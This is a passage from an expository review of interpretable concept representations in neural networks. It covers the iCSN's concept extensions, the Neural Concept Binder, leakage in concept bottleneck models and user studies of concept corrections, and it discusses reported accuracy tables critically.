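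More recent work on language models similarly found that a code can contain a concept without storing it in one place. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) labelled sentences by voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and used sparse autoencoders to split the internal activity of two language models into features. Simple classifiers recovered the concepts almost perfectly. Most features were sensitive to just one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and a classifier generally needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy.

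When Mueller and colleagues also changed the feature most closely associated with a concept, other concepts in the model often changed as well. Good scores for the arrangement of a code therefore do not guarantee that a person can change one concept without affecting others. A swap test could check this for the iCSN by switching an image's shape slot from circle to pentagon.

### Simulated users

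In these experiments, the researchers acted as the user and assumed that their feedback was valid. This is reasonable for a first test of the mechanism, and on ECR there is little doubt about what counts as a pentagon. But the results do not show whether someone unfamiliar with the network would notice the shared slot or choose the right correction.

*Interactive Disentanglement* was typical in this respect. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), an overview that Stammer co-wrote, explains that many studies simulate users because proper user studies take so much effort. It warns that real corrections contain mistakes, especially when they come from non-experts, and that mistaken corrections to explanations can do more damage than wrong labels because they convey more information. In the iCSN, for example, a user who mistakes the green slot for a duplicate of blue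 and forbids it changes the code of every green object, while a wrong label affects one image.

### Adding a half-circle

A user can also add a new basic concept by picking an unused slot in the relevant codebook and assigning the new images to it, with the same penalty as for the pentagons. Stammer and colleagues did this with half-circles, a shape that ECR does not contain, and again simulated the user. They started from the corrected networks, which had two unused slots for shapes.

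The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old abilities when they train on new material. The researchers combined two common remedies. Rehearsal mixes old images with the new ones during training, and knowledge distillation uses the network's earlier outputs as targets. Here the network first computes its codes for the old images. A squared-error term then penalizes changes to these codes while the network learns to represent half-circles in the empty slot. The user therefore has to keep some of the old images.

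In the other extension experiment, described below, Stammer et al. added a superordinate concept, the presence or absence of a white spot. The table gives average probing accuracy for both experiments, with standard deviations.

| New concept | Classifier | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-circle | Decision tree | 78.87% ± 1.31 | 98.30% ± 1.32 |
| Half-circle | Logistic regression | 78.73% ± 1.22 | 98.28% ± 1.33 |
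| Spot | Decision tree | 93.10% ± 4.46 | 99.85% ± 0.30 |
| Spot | Logistic regression | 67.54% ± 9.07 | 98.29% ± 3.42 |

The starting accuracy for half-circles makes sense if the network treated them as one of the shapes it knew. With five equally common shapes, a classifier that cannot distinguish half-circles from, say, circles will get about a fifth of all images wrong, so its accuracy can reach only about 80%. Both classifiers scored just below that. We would expect a similar drop if pentagons and circles had really had identical codes, which makes the near-perfect scores of the uncorrected networks more surprising.

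After the correction, the error was about 1.7%, but the published averages combine old and new shapes. If all the mistakes were on half-circles, the classifiers got roughly one half-circle in twelve wrong. If some were on the old shapes, the network had forgotten a little. Each new shape also needs a free slot, and five of the six shape slots were now in use, leaving room for only one more.

### Adding spots

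A new superordinate concept needs its own codebook. For this experiment, Stammer and colleagues used a version of ECR in which about half of the objects had a white spot at the centre. They imagined a user who at first considers the spots unimportant and later changes their mind.

Such a change is possible only if the network has kept the information. If no pairs of images taught an ordinary iCSN to separate out spots, its encoder might discard them. The researchers therefore included an extra read-out encoder from the start. Unlike the others, it passes a continuous encoding to the decoder, and it is meant to hold whatever the existing slots do not capture. When the user decides that spots matter, a new read-out encoder with a codebook replaces it. The user supplies pairs of images that both have a spot or both lack one, and only the new part has to be trained. The older parts can stay frozen,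 which preserves what they have already learned.

The results suggest that most of the relevant information was already in the code before the correction. If the code had held no trace of the spots, a classifier would have had to guess whether each object had one, and its accuracy could not have been much above 50%. The decision tree already reached 93.10%. The correction turned this information into a simple discrete form, which helped the logistic regression most.

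However, the researchers skipped a difficult step by assuming that the network had correctly learned colour, shape and size with the continuous encoder in place. This isn't guaranteed, because each image keeps its own continuous encoding during a swap. In principle, that encoding could carry everything the decoder needs, including colour and shape, which would make the slots superfluous. The continuous encoding has to be small or uninformative enough to prevent this. Someone also has to include the extra encoder before knowing what it will be needed for.

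### The claim about confounders

Stammer and colleagues remark that the same mechanism could help with confounded data. They say an iCSN can learn to ignore a misleading feature, whereas many other image-generating networks might learn to reproduce it. They offer no experiment to support this.

The claim is plausible for a feature that varies independently of the concepts in the slots, because the continuous encoder could encode it and a later classifier could use only the slots. But a confounder is correlated with one of the concepts. Suppose every blue object in the training data has a white spot. Any two images that share the colour blue then also share the spot, so swapping their colour codes would not show that the slot represents "blue with a spot". A user might notice the spot in the decoder's typical picture, but forbidding the slot would remove blue as well. To separate blue from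 the spot, the user would first have to find blue objects without spots.

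## What later work shows about revising learned concepts

Stammer and colleagues tested the iCSN on single centred objects, using pairs with known shared attributes. Its reconstruction loss may miss fine detail. They expected that more complex scenes might need an extra component to extract the objects first. They also suggested trying the method on medical and scientific images. People often don't know the relevant concepts in such images in advance, which makes match pairing hard to arrange.

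### Learning concepts without pairs

*Neural Concept Binder* (Stammer, Antonia Wüst, David Steinmann and Kersting, 2024) presents a successor, NCB, that learns from single, unlabelled images. NCB first learns a continuous code and then divides it into discrete concepts, whereas the iCSN learns the code and the concepts together.

The continuous part is an existing network called SysBinder, which encodes each object in a scene separately. An object's encoding consists of 8 or 16 blocks of numbers, and each block should come to represent one attribute. A clustering algorithm then groups similar encodings within each block. For every cluster, the NCB stores the average encoding and several actual examples in a table, along with the cluster's number. To describe a new object, it finds the nearest stored encoding in each block:

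$$c_j = v_{jl^*}, \qquad l^* = \arg\min_l\, d(e_{jl}, z_j) .$$

Here $z_j$ is the object's encoding in block $j$, $e_{jl}$ is the $l$-th stored encoding for that block, $v_{jl}$ is the number of its cluster, and $d$ is the distance between two encodings. The result is at most 16 whole numbers per object, compared with 2,048 numbers in the continuous code.

The NCB still learns by redrawing images, but its decoder works from the continuous code, so training no longer forces it to discard shades. The table holds both prototypes and remembered examples, so it also combines the two psychological accounts of categories. When a classifier had only 20 codes to learn from, adding the examples raised its accuracy slightly, from 90.50% to 94.22% on CLEVR-Easy, a set of computer-generated scenes in which objects differ in shape and colour. On CLEVR, where objects also differ in size and material, accuracy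 rose from 87.55% to 88.57%.

Locatello and colleagues' proof implies that, without pairs, nothing guarantees that any block stands for colour, so the person who inspects the result has more work to do. CLEVR has only 15 basic concepts (three shapes, eight colours, two sizes and two materials), but most blocks of the NCB trained on it had up to 50 clusters, and a few had many more. Some of the largest blocks encoded position, which has no natural clusters.

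### Editing a table instead of retraining

A user can merge two clusters for purple by giving them the same number, delete a cluster, or add encodings of a new concept. None of these edits requires training, so they avoid the temperature problem that complicated corrections to the iCSN. Deleting a cluster still carries a risk, because its objects move to the next nearest stored encoding. Users can also inspect what a block encodes by replacing that block of an object's encoding with the same block from another cluster and having the decoder redraw the object. In one example, this changed the object's shape.

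The researchers also taught one NCB model the concepts "left" and "right", either by merging the existing position clusters or by replacing them with chosen examples. Both methods worked because the continuous code had kept the objects' positions. If red and grey objects have similar encodings in a block, no edit to the table will reliably separate them. In that case, the researchers recommend retraining the encoder, for example with the weak supervision from pairs of images used for the iCSN.

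To find out what the discrete codes contained, the researchers trained decision trees to predict the objects' attributes from them. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs, with each tree trained on either 2,000 or 20 codes.

| Code | CLEVR-Easy, 2,000 | CLEVR, 2,000 | CLEVR-Easy, 20 | CLEVR, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCB | 99.02% | 97.26% | 94.22% | 88.57% |
| SysBinder, continuous | 99.83% | 98.86% | 64.88% | 79.11% |
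| SysBinder, made discrete after training | 92.49% | 86.22% | 62.61% | 49.79% |
| SysBinder, temperature lowered in steps | 95.76% | 88.90% | 54.61% | 58.58% |
| SysBinder, low temperature throughout | 22.92% | 36.46% | 22.92% | 36.46% |

The scores in the last row are exactly those of random guessing. On CLEVR-Easy, guessing among three shapes and eight colours gives an average accuracy of 22.92%, and including size and material raises this to 36.46%. A low temperature from the start seems to have prevented the network from learning anything useful, while lowering it gradually worked much better. This supports the iCSN's falling temperature schedule only indirectly, because SysBinder has a different design and learned without pairs. The gradual version was also unreliable on CLEVR, with a standard deviation of almost 15 points across the three runs.

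With 2,000 training codes, the NCB did slightly worse than the continuous code, as expected after so much compression. Its advantage appears when the classifier has few examples. A classifier that has seen only 20 objects can hardly learn to identify a colour by combining many entries, so the high scores suggest that the NCB arranges its concepts simply. Probing with few examples is therefore more informative about a code's arrangement than the nearly perfect scores on ECR were. Replacing the NCB's clustering method with k-means, which is simpler, lowered accuracy on CLEVR with 20 training codes to 73.52%.

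### Corrections that helped and corrections that hurt

The researchers then used the codes to solve Sudoku puzzles with pictures in place of digits. All the pictures for one digit share certain attributes, so every 1 might be a yellow sphere. A classifier learns from a few examples which objects stand for which digit, and an ordinary Sudoku program then solves the puzzle. Each puzzle starts with 51 pictures, and one misclassified picture can make it unsolvable. If errors were independent, the classifier would need to classify about 98.7% of the pictures correctly to solve half the puzzles.

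The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved with one or ten examples per digit. The last row is for a network trained with labels for the objects' attributes.

| Concepts | CLEVR-Easy, 1 example | CLEVR-Easy, 10 examples | CLEVR, 1 example | CLEVR, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCB, uncorrected | 6.1% | 63.2% | 0.0% | 38.2% |
| NCB, corrected by GPT-4 | 34.6% | 61.8% | 1.1% | 27.8% |
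| NCB, simulated human corrections | 54.4% | 70.1% | 3.2% | 49.0% |
| Supervised network | 35.2% | 44.4% | 54.9% | 77.7% |

GPT-4, a language model that can also interpret images, described example objects from each cluster. The researchers deleted a cluster if its examples had nothing in common and merged clusters that shared a property. These corrections helped with one or three examples per digit but hurt with five or ten. GPT-4's descriptions were inconsistent, so the procedure removed distinctions that the classifier could have used. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the result is better evidence about the effects of inconsistent feedback than about how well a current model would correct the table.

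The researchers simulated human corrections with a decision tree that learned to predict the true attributes from the NCB's clusters. They then deleted the clusters that mattered little to its predictions. Like the simulated feedback in 2022, this requires labels that a real user might not have. Results also varied greatly across the three trained networks, with standard deviations often above 20 points. When the researchers left out networks with poor continuous encodings, the success rate after simulated corrections on CLEVR with ten examples rose from 49.0% to 72.7%, so a good encoding mattered at least as much as the corrections.

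The researchers also used the NCB to partly test the 2022 remark about confounders. They used a simplified version of CLEVR-Hans3 with one object per rule, in which grey was again the confounder for large cubes. A classifier using the NCB's concepts scored 99.22% on confounded images but 79.29% on unconfounded ones. Penalising explanations that relied on grey, as in earlier XIL, improved the score on unconfounded images. Setting the grey concepts to zero and retraining the classifier improved it further, although the researchers tried this on only one model.

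However, the NCB learned its concepts from ordinary CLEVR scenes, in which grey is not tied to cubes. Only the classifier was trained on confounded images. The experiment therefore doesn't test the harder case, in which the confounder is present while the network learns its concepts.

Even here, grey was spread across several clusters. In one model the researchers inspected, the classifier recognised large grey cubes mainly from five clusters, four of which contained grey objects. To remove grey completely, a user would have to find every grey cluster, and might lose some information about red because one of them also contained red objects. The five clusters also suggested the rule "a large grey object", which doesn't mention the cube shape.

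### Concepts with names

Most researchers have since taken a different approach, using concept bottleneck models, which first identify concepts in an input and then compute their answer from those concepts alone. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-authored by Stammer, covers more than 100 works on these models, including 6 from 2022 and 50 from 2025.

Knab and colleagues distinguish the semantics of a model's concepts (which concepts it uses and what they mean) from their grounding (how the model links them to patterns in the data). They classify the iCSN as a model whose semantics come from people and whose grounding comes from disentanglement. The iCSN uses a discrete code and generates images, while most of the other models they cover use continuous codes and classify their inputs.

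More than half of the 2025 models in their overview take at least some of their concepts from language models or vision-language models, which connect pictures with text. A language model may suggest "striped chest" for recognising birds, and a vision-language model then measures how well each photograph matches the phrase. People then have much less labelling to do, and every concept has a name from the start. But the name doesn't guarantee that the model detects the right thing. A model might recognise "outdoors" by grass, for example, and a user who trusted the name could miss the mistake more easily than one who had to work out what an unnamed slot represented.

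Knab and colleagues also conclude in their survey that the best type of concept representation depends on the task and the available supervision, so discrete concepts are not always preferable. Continuous codes are easier to train and can express degrees, but they are more prone to leakage, in which a concept's representation carries information that does not belong to it. Discrete codes suit logical rules and corrections but are harder to learn and can be too rigid for subtle concepts. Some models represent each concept as a probability distribution to express uncertainty, but this takes more computation.

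### Why leakage makes corrections unreliable

Concept bottleneck models usually learn from concept labels, yet they leak as well. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain that training requires each part of the code to predict its concept but does not stop it from storing anything else. To measure the excess, they chose a feature $n$ that was not among the concepts and estimated

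$$\frac{H(n\mid c)-H(n\mid c,z)}{H(n)},$$

where $H$ is uncertainty, $c$ stands for the true concept labels and $z$ for the model's code. The ratio is zero if the code reveals nothing about $n$ beyond what the labels already do.

On Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated rooms with one object each, the models had to identify the object's shape. The concept values in an ordinary concept bottleneck model removed 18.1% of the uncertainty about wall and floor colour, although neither was a permitted concept. They also contained information about orientation, which was irrelevant to the task. On photographs, correcting several concepts in such a model could increase its errors, because changing a concept's value also changes any other information that value encodes.

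Almudévar and colleagues added a penalty that pulls the code for each concept value towards a fixed point, much as the iCSN is designed to give all blue objects the same code. On Shapes3D, the strongest version eliminated the measured leakage, but accuracy fell from 100% to 30.1%, so the original model must have relied heavily on information outside the concepts it was meant to use. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, leakage hardly changed (from 18.5% to 17.6%), and accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5%.

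Choosing exactly one slot limits leakage but does not rule it out. A choice among six slots can carry about 2.6 bits of information, while two equally common sizes need only 1 bit. This leaves about 1.6 bits in the iCSN's size codebook, enough to also record whether an object is a pentagon. A block with 50 clusters can carry up to 5.6 bits. Spare slots and clusters are convenient, but they leave more room for information about other concepts.

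### What happens when real people make corrections

Few studies of concept models involve real users. Furby (2025), in *Interpreting Concept Models For Effective Human-Machine Collaboration*, asked 12 people with expertise in skin disease to classify ten images each with the help of a concept bottleneck model. Participants could change the concepts the model had detected, and seven of them made 93 changes in total. These changes often made the concepts more accurate but on average did not improve the model's diagnoses. Only 14 changes altered a diagnosis. Furby suspects that people corrected concepts they considered important, while the model gave more weight to others.

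This study was small and had no group working without the model. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole et al., 2026) reports two larger experiments with 705 participants in total. In one, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, using somewhat subjective concepts such as time pressure. In the other, participants distinguished two species of sparrow by visible features. Each participant classified ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. The table shows participants' accuracy with different kinds of help.

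| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that participants could change | 83% | 83% |

Being able to change the concepts added almost nothing on average. One reason is that about a third of the participants who had this option never used it. Among the rest, accuracy on sparrows was 86%, which was better than with the model's answer alone, but the difference was barely significant ($p = 0.049$). People who chose to make corrections may also have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues think motivation isn't the full explanation, because excluding participants who made no corrections made no difference for emails. However, the two tasks differ in many ways, so this comparison is weak evidence.

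Participants tended to change concepts the model had got wrong more often than those it had got right. With sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones, so most of the errors remained. Participants who made corrections rated the model slightly lower on whether it could outperform a novice, perhaps because they had seen more of its mistakes.

All these people corrected one case at a time. Marking a bird's chest as striped may change the model's answer for that bird, but it doesn't change the model itself. Revising a representation changes how the network encodes every later image, so the correction continues to have an effect, whether helpful or harmful. It also requires a different skill, since the user has to judge whether a group of images belongs together, often without a name for the group. Bogani and colleagues mention two earlier works on users correcting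 prototypes, but note that most studies of concept explanations don't measure whether people and models make better decisions together. Their own results therefore suggest what might go wrong when people revise concepts, but don't show how often it would.

### From single concepts to combinations

Stammer still favours communication through concepts, arguing on a personal research page stored in April 2026 that AI systems need to explain their decisions in "verifiable, concept-level statements". In the research profile at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, Stammer puts more emphasis on compositionality, which means building complex descriptions from simpler parts. Stammer asks there whether the right parts are concepts, objects, relations or programs, and rejects the idea that a model must become less expressive to be easier to understand.

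The iCSN shows the appeal of this view on a small scale. Its 18 slots can form 216 descriptions, and another codebook of six would raise that to 1,296 while giving the user only six more slots to inspect. But this works only if each slot means the same thing in every combination. The iCSN also describes only a single object, so it cannot express that one object is behind another or that two have the same colour.
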